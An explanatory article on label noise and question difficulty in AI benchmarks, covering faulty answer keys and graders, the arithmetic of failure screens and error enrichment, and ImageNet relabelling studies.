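# Label Noise and Question Difficulty in AI Benchmarks

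## What do "difficulty" and "label noise" mean in a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. In some benchmarks, the model names the object in a photograph. In others, it solves school arithmetic problems or repairs real software. Each question or task is called an *item* and comes with an *answer key*, which defines what counts as correct. The key may be a number, the letter of a multiple-choice option, or a set of tests that a program has to pass. A *grader* checks the model's answer against the key and marks it right or wrong. Some graders are short programs that look for an exact match, while others are language models that judge whether two answers are equivalent. Accuracy, the figure reported on leaderboards, is the share of items that the grader marks right.

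All of this assumes that the key is correct, that the question has an answer and that the grader can recognise it. If any of these assumptions is false for an item, it is a *faulty item*. *Label noise* is the presence of faulty items in a benchmark, and the *noise rate* is the share of items that are faulty. (The term "label noise" comes from image classification, where the key is a label attached to a picture.) Models lose marks on both hard and faulty items, so a low score raises the questions of whether faulty items are more common where models do badly and how much of the poor performance they explain.

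### Faulty items

The simplest labeling error is a wrong answer key. If an item asks for 17 × 6 and the key is 112, a model that correctly answers 102 gets no credit.

A question may also be ambiguous or have no answer. "How many days lie between Monday and Friday?" allows both three and four, so if the key lists only one, a reasonable answer will be marked wrong. Specialist questions can have the same flaw, but it is harder to spot. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-level problem that asked for an energy to three decimals without specifying a convention for its units of spin. Two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

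A faulty grader can score answers incorrectly even when the question and answer key are both sound. For example, if the key is 1/2 and the model answers 0.5, a grader that compares characters will mark the answer wrong. Ansari's team found a similar error in a problem about the tension in a rope, where a formula-matching grader gave zero to an answer that matches the key after multiplying its numerator and denominator by √6.

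The last category is contested facts. For example, an item asks for the longest river in the world and the key is the Nile, although some measurements put the Amazon ahead. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists items with no stable best answer, including those that depend on a convention, as one of three recurring sources of label noise. Such items may do little harm in training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor benchmark items because each label is treated as the truth.

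A benchmark's noise rate depends heavily on whether grading errors are counted. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 5% invalid questions for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. But according to Stanford AI Lab, when people inspected the first 100 problems as graded by one public leaderboard, they judged about 30 faulty, about 28 of them because of the grading.

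*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known early count of label errors across many datasets. It used an algorithm to search ten common test sets of images, text and audio for items whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item sent for review, and the item counted as an error if fewer than three of them backed the existing label. On average, 3.3% of labels were wrong, which is a lower bound because the crowd workers saw only flagged items. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the count was 6%. Experts then checked a sample of the unflagged ImageNet photographs and found errors in 16% of them, which raised the estimate for ImageNet towards 20%.

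Other counts for ImageNet fall in between. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of labels are wrong according to one human relabeling of the same 50,000 photographs and 15.7% according to another. Part of the spread comes from the rule for photographs that show several things, so a noise rate is of little use without its counting rule. If a picture contains a dog and a ball and its label is "ball", Guo counts the label as correct. Northcutt and colleagues counted such pictures as errors when most workers saw both objects.

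### Mistakes and disagreements

People who label data disagree for both valid and invalid reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reserves "annotation error" for labels assigned for an invalid reason, such as a slip of the mouse or a misread instruction. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce these errors. The paper uses "human label variation" for disagreement that arises because the task is open to more than one reading or asks for a judgment on which reasonable people differ. No amount of training should eliminate this variation.

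*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two annotators who decide whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One always answers yes and the other always answers no, because they have different thresholds, not because either is careless. The paper also shows that the link between ambiguity and error depends on what counts as an error. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items, then reviewed the labels, including their own, two months later. When an error meant departing from the group's consensus, the odds of one were nine times higher on ambiguous items. The odds were somewhat lower on ambiguous items when an error meant a label that the annotator no longer endorsed on review. The ninefold figure results partly from how the researchers identified ambiguous items, which was from the annotations themselves.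 Still, the contrast suggests that ambiguity made annotators depart from the majority without making them contradict themselves.

An *audit* is a fresh check of a benchmark's items against evidence other than the existing key. When each item has one key, an auditor who treats every split vote as a labelling mistake will overcount such mistakes. An item with a split vote may well be faulty because it has no single right answer, but a different key will not repair it.

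### False rejection and false acceptance

A faulty item can cause two kinds of grading error. *False rejection* means marking a right answer wrong, like the 102 above, which makes models look weaker than they are. *False acceptance* means marking a wrong answer right, which makes models look stronger than they are. For example, a model that multiplies incorrectly and answers 112 gets the point.

Graders that reject fewer correct answers often accept more wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a grader that required an exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which only required one text to contain the other, rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

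A model can learn the mistakes in an answer key, so false acceptance isn't always luck. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on only those ImageNet photographs where reviewers had agreed on a better label. The large classifier NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation they offer is that large models learn the labellers' systematic errors. The rankings hardly changed across all of ImageNet, since these photographs are a small part of it.

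### Observed and true difficulty

The *observed difficulty* of an item is the share of models, or of attempts, that the benchmark marks wrong on it. Its *true difficulty* is the share that the benchmark would mark wrong if the item had no fault. When the question is sound and only the key or the grader is at fault, simple bookkeeping connects the two:

observed difficulty = true difficulty + false rejections − false acceptances,

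with each term a share of all attempts on the item. Let ten models try 17 × 6 with its wrong key. Nine answer 102 and one answers 112. True difficulty is 10%, false rejections are 90% and false acceptances 10%, so observed difficulty is 90%. Now take a hard logic puzzle with a correct key that nine of the ten models get wrong. Its observed difficulty is 90% as well.

Nobody could tell these two items apart from those percentages alone. A benchmark score is computed from a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each model and a column for each item, and the table doesn't show why an answer received a zero. Ansari and colleagues sort the possible causes into model error, grader error and benchmark error. Only model error is a *genuine failure*, an answer that is wrong by the correct standard. They needed physicists to read the questions, answer keys and models' answers to identify the cause.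 A question with no correct answer has no true difficulty until someone repairs it.

Both quantities also depend on which models take the test, so a "hard" item is one that is hard for those models. An item that every model failed two years ago may be trivial for today's models, even though the item has not changed. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that a difficulty estimate from a single model probably mixes the demands of the item with that model's particular weaknesses.

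Difficulty for people is a third quantity, and a poor proxy for the other two. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 21 language models on exam questions with those of students. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models' and students' difficulty rankings had a correlation of 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On SAT mathematics it was 0.39. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Part of the mismatch is a ceiling effect, since most of the medical questions were easy for the models and so differed little in difficulty.

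Tasks that are harder for people can even be easier for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on elementary tasks and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies across 19 kinds of task. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models struggled to count objects in pictures. This pattern may not hold for questions in general, because the researchers kept only candidate questions that at least one model got wrong, and the human and model scores come from different sets of questions. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models mostly did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had answered correctly, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong.

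People write most answer keys. If people and models make mistakes on different questions, the questions that key-writers get wrong are not necessarily the ones that are hard for models.

### False ceilings

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that capability measurements inform the company's deployment and safety decisions. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, which is the argument that a system is safe enough to release. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. If a benchmark measures a dangerous ability, false rejections are the more worrying error because they make the model look less dangerous than it is.

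Label noise can also limit how high a model scores, and readers then mistake that limit for a limit of AI. Low results on physics benchmarks had suggested that the best models still struggled with advanced physics. After the audit by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Nearly all of that rise comes from removing 86 questions. The model averaged 47.3% on 202 questions before the audit and 78.7% on the remaining 116 after it, or about 95 correct answers before and 91 after. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but on this benchmark, as on three of the other five in the study, the auditors examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run. They were unlikely to find defective questions that the model had been marked correct on,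 so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

### Items, subjects and whole benchmarks

The claim that noise is higher where models score lower can apply to single items, parts of a benchmark, or whole benchmarks. For single items, it means that an item most models fail is more likely to be faulty than one most models pass. For parts of a benchmark, it means, for example, that the noise rate is higher in law than in elementary mathematics if models score lower in law, or higher in the top tier of difficulty than in the bottom one. For whole benchmarks, it means that those with low scores contain a larger share of faulty items than those with high scores. People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true while another is false.

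Suppose two benchmarks each have 1,000 items, 20 of which are faulty and always marked wrong. A model fails 50 items on the easy benchmark and 500 on the hard one. Both benchmarks have a noise rate of 2%, so score and noise are unrelated across the two. Across individual items, however, failure and noise are as strongly related as they could be, because the model fails every faulty item. Faulty items make up 40% of the failures on the easy benchmark and 4% on the hard one, so a failure on the easy benchmark gives more reason to suspect the answer key.

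Comparing the error rates of whole benchmarks also does not show whether difficulty or poor checking caused the errors. In the ten test sets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. Simple datasets had fewer errors, and datasets that people had carefully curated had fewer than those with more automatically collected labels. QuickDraw may be noisier because doodles are hard to recognise or because nobody checked them closely.

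## Why do wrong labels gather among the questions models fail?

If someone swaps the answer keys of 5% of a benchmark's items at random, regardless of difficulty, an auditor who checks only the items that a strong model failed will find far more than 5% of them faulty. This is because the model fails nearly every item with a swapped key and few of the others. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, calls faulty items like these "pseudo-hard questions".

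### Faults scattered at random

Let p be the noise rate, a the model's accuracy on sound items, and g its credit rate, which is the share of faulty items on which it gets the point anyway. The score is then

S = (1 − p)a + pg.

The model fails a share 1 − S of all items. The items that are both faulty and failed make up a share p(1 − g) of the benchmark, so

faulty share of failures = p(1 − g) / (1 − S).

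Take 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, and set g to 0, so that the model never gets the point on a faulty item.

| Accuracy on sound items | Failures on sound items | Failures on faulty items | Score | Faulty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 475 | 50 | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.90 | 95 | 50 | 85.5% | 34.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 50 | 94.1% | 84% |

The weakest model fails so many sound items that the 50 faulty ones make up only a small share of its failures. The strongest model fails nine or ten sound items, so about five in six of its failures are on faulty ones. The benchmark is the same in all three rows, but its faulty items account for a larger share of failures as models improve.

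When g is 0, the share of failures that are on faulty items is p divided by the failure rate. That share reaches half when the failure rate falls to twice p, which here means a score of 90%.

Some answers marked wrong on faulty items really are wrong. A model that gets half of the sound items right would presumably also get about half of the 50 faulty ones wrong under a correct key. Correcting the keys would turn only about 25 of its 525 failures, or 5%, into passes. For the strongest model, it would turn nearly all 50 failures on faulty items into passes.

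Older benchmarks show the pattern clearly, because models have nearly solved them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen such benchmarks and ran the leading models of January 2025 on them. On most of the fifteen, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures. The remaining failures were real mistakes, some of them on simple questions. Most models misidentified what "it" was in a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink." When a question asked for the second of two events, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score about 95%, assuming that only noise is left, so they stop seeing failures like these.

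The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues is a more extreme case. On four of the benchmarks, the auditors saw only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. They attributed 143 of these 250 failures to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. Faults in the question, key or grader accounted for 95% of the failures because the model was strong and these benchmarks had far more than 5% noise.

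### Points on faulty items

The credit rate g is rarely zero. Faulty items are overrepresented among failures only if the model gets the point less often on them than on sound items (g < a). If g is 0.5 in the example above, the model with 50% accuracy fails faulty and sound items equally often, so 5% of its failures are faulty items, the same share as in the whole benchmark. For the model with 99% accuracy, the share is still 72%.

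The size of g depends on the fault. When the key is a wrong number, g is near zero, since a model seldom gives the same wrong number. An ambiguous question can have a high g, because the model may well read it the way its writer did. The rate can also be high for photographs. Guo reports that the median ImageNet classifier fails only 53% of the wrongly labelled images, so g is about 0.47.

An audit that looks only at failures makes g seem lower than it is. Two benchmarks in the study by Ansari and colleagues illustrate this. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where the auditors saw only failures, solving the score formula with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores before and after the audit gives a g of about 5%. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, the auditors examined every question, including those the model had got right, and found 30 flawed. The model had scored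 61%. The 20 sound questions could contribute at most 40 percentage points, so the model must have got the point on at least 35% of the flawed ones.

The same reasoning gives a quick check on any claimed noise rate. If 5% of items are said to be faulty and a model scores 97%, either its g is at least 40% or the 5% is too high. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved that no classifier can expect to score above 1 − p, and that a perfect classifier's expected score is exactly 1 − p, if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class and the right label remains the most common one in every class. If a model scores above 1 − p by more than luck, then either it is picking up something about the mistakes themselves or the noise is of another kind.

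Someone who knows p and g can work back from the score to the accuracy on sound items:

a = (S − pg) / (1 − p).

Epidemiologists use the same algebra to correct the results of an imperfect medical test. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test. The estimated HIV rate falls from 5.3% to 2.4%, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 points. The correction removes the bias but can leave a very uncertain figure, mostly because the test's error rates are also estimates. On a benchmark, g has to be estimated too. If S is 85.5% and p is 5%, then a is 90% when g is 0 and 87.4% when g is 0.5.

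### Failure screens

Some benchmark builders collect candidate items and keep only those that chosen models get wrong. Such a rule is a *failure screen*, and the items it keeps are its survivors. Let f be the share of all candidates that survive and c the share of faulty candidates that survive. Faulty survivors then make up p × c of the candidates, and

share faulty among survivors = p × c / f.

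With one model and one attempt, f is 1 − S and c is 1 − g, so this reduces to the earlier formula. Whenever c exceeds f, faulty items make up a larger share of the survivors than of the candidates, an increase called *error enrichment*. In Guo's ImageNet figures, 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 3.8% of images that survived the strictest screen. About 21% of the wrongly labelled images therefore survived that screen, compared with under 2% of the others.

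Requiring more models to fail an item usually raises the share of faulty items further, but not always. Suppose that 5% of candidates are faulty and that each model gets 70% of sound items right and 10% of faulty ones. Among the items that one model fails, 14% are faulty. If the models fail independently, requiring a second model to fail raises the share to 32%, and a third raises it to 59%, because all three models rarely fail the same sound item. Now suppose that the models all fail the same 30% of sound items. Adding models then removes no more sound items, but it still removes a few faulty ones that the new models get right by chance. With three models the share is 11%, slightly lower than with one.

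Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. They share many weaknesses, so assuming independent errors overstates the enrichment, but they also make scattered mistakes that a second or third model filters out. Repeated attempts by one model, as in the physics audit, work similarly by removing questions that the model failed once by bad luck.

### Two routes from difficulty to noise

The faults described so far have nothing to do with how hard the items are. They gather among the questions models fail because a faulty item causes good answers to be marked wrong, so the item looks hard.

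True difficulty may also cause both wrong labels and model failures. When a question is hard, the person writing the answer key is more likely to get it wrong, and so is the model. Wrong labels and model failures would then tend to occur on the same questions, even if no model ever lost a point because of a wrong key.

*A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) makes a similar distinction between noise that occurs completely at random, noise that depends only on the true class, and noise that also depends on the item's features, such as mistakes on borderline cases. The mechanical link holds under all three types, but the causal link requires the third. At the time, researchers had not settled which type was the most realistic.

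The remedy depends on why wrong labels gather among the questions models fail. If the only reason is that wrong labels cause correct answers to be marked as failures, checking the failed questions will find most of the wrong labels, and hard questions need no more care in writing than easy ones. If annotators also make more mistakes on hard questions, those questions need better annotators.

We can't distinguish the two from a list of failures. Suppose there are 500 easy items with a true accuracy of 0.95 and 500 hard items with a true accuracy of 0.40, and g is 0. We can compare two cases, each with 50 faulty items.

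| | Faults at random | Faults follow difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items, easy half | 25 (5%) | 10 (2%) |
| Faulty items, hard half | 25 (5%) | 40 (8%) |
| Faulty share of all failures | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy on sound items | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy on the faulty items once repaired | 68% | 51% |

In both cases, an auditor who checked every failure would find about 14% of them faulty, even though the two halves are equally noisy in the first case and the hard half has four times the noise of the easy half in the second.

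Wrong labels may gather among failed questions only because a wrong key marks correct answers as failures, or because harder questions are more prone to labeling errors. To tell these apart, auditors first need a measure of difficulty that does not rely on the key, such as how long specialists take to solve a question or how many steps its solution has. They then check a random sample of questions at each level of difficulty, including questions the models passed. If the share of wrong labels is the same at every level, the link comes only from the scoring. If it rises with difficulty, something connected with difficulty is producing the errors.

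The other is how models do on faulty items after someone repairs them, as in the last row of the table. If faults occurred at random, models should score as well on the repaired items as on the rest. Lower accuracy on them suggests that the faulty items were harder to begin with. This comparison can also mislead, because a repair that adds a missing assumption can make a question easier, and auditors who found the faults by looking at failures will have missed the faulty items that models passed.

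A noise rate that rises with difficulty doesn't prove that difficulty caused the errors. The hard items may come from different writers than the easy ones, or from a subject with fewer reviewers. The cleanest test would be to give the same annotators items of varied difficulty with known answers, and count their mistakes at each level.

### Gaps between easy and hard subsets

Benchmarks often report separate scores for easy and hard questions. Noise lowers the score a on each subset by p(a − g). This loss is larger on the subset where the model scores higher, so equal noise in both subsets shrinks the gap between their scores.

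Take true accuracies of 0.95 on the easy subset and 0.40 on the hard one, with g at 0.

| Noise, easy | Noise, hard | Score, easy | Score, hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 40.0% | 55.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 85.5% | 36.0% | 49.5 |
| 5% | 10% | 90.3% | 36.0% | 54.3 |
| 5% | 30% | 90.3% | 28.0% | 62.3 |

With 10% noise everywhere, the measured gap between easy and hard questions is smaller than the true 55 points. With 5% noise in the easy subset and 30% in the hard one, the measured gap is larger than the true one. People are most likely to misjudge the third row, where the hard subset has twice the noise of the easy one but the measured gap is still slightly smaller than the true one.

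Noise widens the gap only if the hard subset loses more than the easy one:

p(hard) × [a(hard) − g(hard)] > p(easy) × [a(easy) − g(easy)].

If the model gets no credit on faulty items (g = 0), noise widens the gap only when the ratio of the hard subset's noise rate to the easy subset's is greater than the ratio of the true accuracies, 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. With 5% noise in the easy subset, the hard subset needs almost 12%. If the model gets credit on a quarter of faulty items in both subsets, the hard subset needs more than 23%. If the model does worse on sound hard items than on faulty ones, noise in the hard subset raises its score there and cannot widen the gap.

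*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that faulty items concentrated in certain domains or levels of difficulty can bias a benchmark systematically. The direction of that bias depends on how concentrated the faults are and how good the model is, so knowing that hard questions are noisier isn't enough to predict it. A weak model gets few hard items right, so wrong labels on those items can't lower its score much. With the noise rates in the last row of the table, a model that truly scores 0.95 on easy questions and 0.10 on hard ones would show a gap of 83 points, two less than the true 85.

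Medical research has the same problem when it compares two groups of patients. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) whose questionnaire misclassified some men. The drug beat the placebo by 34 percentage points in the raw data and by 41 after a correction that assumed the questionnaire was equally inaccurate in both groups. When accuracy differs between groups, the measured effect can be too small or too large. In simulations for *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, tests that missed more infections among the unvaccinated than among the vaccinated made the vaccine look weaker than it was. Swapping the two miss rates made it look stronger, as long as the tests gave no false positives.

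### Gaps between models

Two models that take the same test face the same faulty items, so p is equal for both. Subtracting one score from the other gives

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₂) + p(g₁ − g₂).

If both models are marked correct on faulty items equally often, the last term disappears, and noise multiplies the gap by 1 − p without changing the models' order. With 10% noise, a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.

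The physics audit allows a rough test of this rule, because Ansari and colleagues report scores before and after correction. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over three other models and the lead the rule predicts on the uncorrected benchmark. The predicted lead is the corrected lead times 1 − p, where p is 86/202 for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 30/50 for CMT-Benchmark.

| Benchmark | Other model | Corrected lead | Predicted original lead | Actual original lead |
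|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | Qwen3.8-27B | 39.9 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| HLE physics | GLM-5.3-Flash | 27.6 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| HLE physics | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | 32.7 | 13.1 | 33.5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.5 | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.2 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

The rule works well on the HLE questions and badly on CMT-Benchmark. On the HLE questions, the auditors had picked out faults that made GPT-5.6 Sol lose the point every time, and the other models seldom got the point either, so g was low for every model and could not differ much between them. On CMT-Benchmark, many flawed questions were evidently still answerable. GPT-5.6 Sol must have got the point on flawed questions about 34 percentage points more often than Qwen3.8-27B to produce its original lead. It was probably better at working out what the question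 writer had meant, although the repairs may also have changed how hard the questions were. Flawed questions of this sort still separate strong models from weak ones, so a benchmark can keep most of its ability to rank models even when 60% of its questions are flawed.

On tasks with only two possible answers, a model gets the point on a wrongly keyed item exactly when its answer is wrong. If faults are random, a model with true accuracy a therefore gets credit on a share g = 1 − a of the faulty items. The better model gets less credit on these items, so the gap between two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2p instead of 1 − p, where p is the share of items that are faulty.

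The best spam filters make fewer mistakes than the people who label the mail. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) considers a case where 6% of the labels are wrong. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will then have a measured error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, and a filter with a true error rate of 1% will have one between 5% and 7%, depending on how many of its mistakes match those in the labels. The worse filter can score better if it repeats enough of the labellers' mistakes, as the larger ImageNet classifiers in the study by Northcutt and colleagues did on the relabelled photographs.

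Faulty graders can also reverse the ranking of models. PHYBench, one of the six physics benchmarks, used the formula-matching grader that gave zero to the correct rope-tension answer. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6 Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues changed the grader and dropped 13 flawed questions, both models scored about 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 13 dropped questions, so removing them favoured that model. But that could have closed at most 12 points of the 20-point gap, so at least 8 points of Gemini's lead came from the grader.

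## Are wrong labels more common among the items models fail?

On ImageNet, wrong labels are more common among the items models fail. Of the photographs that one standard classifier misses, 28% have a wrong label, compared with 6% of those it gets right. Most audits can't make this comparison because they check only the items that models fail, and it also requires a noise rate for the items they pass.

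In a sample of 100 problems from UGPhysics, an undergraduate physics benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 22 on every attempt. Ansari and colleagues checked those 22 and found a flawed question or answer key in 18 (82%). They did not check the other 78, so this rate cannot be compared with the rate among solved problems.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, has the same gap, though it found far fewer errors. The researchers checked the original exam papers for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions and none in two other exams with a total of 48. They attributed the other failures to hard questions, questions that depend on an image, and questions that refer to other questions the model never saw. A question that refers to something the model can't see is faulty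 even if its key is right, so there were more than two faulty items.

### Two relabellings of ImageNet

ImageNet allows a proper comparison because two teams have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images, which researchers use for testing. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object that stands out at first glance and belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. The annotators worked through related classes together and could see suggestions from models. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed no object from any class. One of the subtler errors was a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper", which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

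The earlier relabelling is from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). Raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed, so an object could go unrecorded if no model proposed its class.

Guo uses the newer relabelling as the main standard and the older one as a check. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images, but of the 9,858 images with a wrong label under at least one, only 3,008 have a wrong label under both. The exact percentages below therefore depend on which relabelling is used, but both show the same pattern.

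Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images. Sixty-seven were trained on ImageNet's training labels, 22 match pictures to class names without that training, and 14 were first trained on much larger collections. The main screens use 66 of the first group. The table below is based on Guo's counts for the 48,912 images with a settled annotation. A classifier is "right" if it predicts the original label.

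| Images | Number | Wrong labels (approx.) | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | 11,518 | 3,180 | 28% |
| The same ResNet-50 is right | 37,394 | 2,230 | 6% |
| All 66 classifiers are wrong | 1,833 | 1,120 | 61% |
| At least one of the 66 is right | 47,079 | 4,290 | 9% |

All 66 classifiers fail on 1,892 images, 59 of which have no settled annotation. The 61% figure stays between 60% and 63% whether those 59 are all counted as right or all as wrong. Under the older relabelling, the figure is 69%.

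The strictest screen, which keeps only the images that all 66 classifiers fail, misses about four-fifths of ImageNet's wrong labels, because at least one classifier makes the same mistake as the answer key and is scored as correct. Such a match is more likely with more classifiers, but even the failures of the single ResNet-50 include only 59% of the wrong labels. Checking the items models fail is therefore a quick way to find wrong labels, but it misses many of them.

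Wrong labels make up a larger share of the failures of more accurate classifiers, as the arithmetic in the previous section implies. The share rises from 18% for AlexNet, which scores 56.5% on ImageNet, to 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers, which scores 88.4%.

Many of the mislabelled images are probably also hard to identify. Volkov and colleagues also scored models against the corrected labels. On single-object images whose original label was right, GPT-5.4 scored 81% and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 97%. On those whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%. EVA-02 may have learned the labellers' mistakes from the training images, but that explanation fits a general-purpose model like GPT-5.4 less well.

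### Images that every classifier misses

Few of ImageNet's unanimous failures are clear pictures of things that models can't recognise, which is what people who build a benchmark from failures hope to collect. Besides the 61% with a wrong label, another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier can name something that is in the picture and still be marked wrong. For 71% of these images, at least one of the 66 classifiers named a class that the annotators had found in the picture. Only 204 images, or 11%, have a correct label and show a single labelled object that no classifier named.

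More attempts do not help separate the hard images from the mislabelled ones. Guo gave the classifiers eight new random crops of each surviving image, and they predicted the original label in 0.7% of cases. Classifiers keep failing on mislabelled images just as they do on hard ones, because cropping an image does not correct its label.

Screening for images that most classifiers miss does find some that are hard even though their labels are correct. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers miss, 42% of which have a wrong label, and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirm as showing only the object in the label. Thirty-six classifiers not used in the screen averaged 44% accuracy on these 444 images, compared with 79% on ImageNet as a whole. On the full 5,735 they averaged 22%, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. The confirmed images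 are therefore much harder than average, but not as hard as the accuracy on the full 5,735 suggests.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split. It reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top classifiers made on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per image. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were actually correct, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

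An earlier study found that label errors played a much smaller role. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven very different models and found that 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images were "trivial" (at most one model failed) and 11.5% "impossible" (at most one model succeeded). It concludes that label errors amplify the split between trivial and impossible images but do not cause it, and have only a minor influence on the size of the impossible group. Guo cites the paper as finding that images all models get wrong are disproportionately mislabelled or impossible, which is a stronger claim about labels than the paper makes.

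Much of the difference probably comes from how many label errors each study could detect. Meding and colleagues relied on errors flagged by an algorithm. The list they cite, from Northcutt and colleagues, covers about 6% of the images, which is a lower bound on the error rate. In Guo's data, 41% of the labels are wrong in a group of similar size (the 10.8% of images that four chosen models all miss), so label errors still leave most of that group unexplained.

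Meding and colleagues removed the known label errors and asked eight people to describe a sample of the remaining images. Models averaged 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on images without one. They averaged 61% when the object looked normal and 34% when it looked very odd. Cluttered scenes and strange views therefore make models fail even when nobody has found fault with the label, which fits the large share of multi-object scenes among the images that remained in Guo's study.

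### Strictness and the share of wrong labels

Guo built 462 screens from the 66 classifiers by requiring more of them to fail, or requiring each to fail on more random crops. The share of wrong labels among the survivors depended mostly on how many images survived, and much less on how Guo had made the screen stricter. One formula fits all 462 with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

share wrong among survivors ≈ 1.3 × p × f^(−0.47),

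where p is the noise rate of the whole pool and f the share of images that survive. With p at 11.1% and f at 10.8%, it gives 41%.

Each time the number of surviving images halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4, because the halving removes only about 31% of the remaining wrongly labelled images but more than half of the correctly labelled ones. The factor is 1.34 when the screen requires more models to fail and 1.49 when it requires one model to fail on more crops. The formula is only an empirical fit. It gives 1.3p for a screen that keeps every image, where the correct value is p, the share of wrong labels in the full set.

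The curve was fitted to one family of classifiers, but it also did well on screens built from the other two, with an average error of 2.4 points for each family over 394 screens in total. This is only a limited test, because the images and their labels were the same. The next table shows harder tests. For the first three rows, Guo applied the selection rules of published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images. The last three rows use ImageNet-V2, a new set of 10,000 photographs that other researchers collected by ImageNet's procedure, with a separate human relabelling as the standard.

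| Screen | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on 324 zoomed crops | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one model, choosing among 200 classes, fails on ten crops | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-V2: one ResNet-50 fails | 27.1% | 26.5% |
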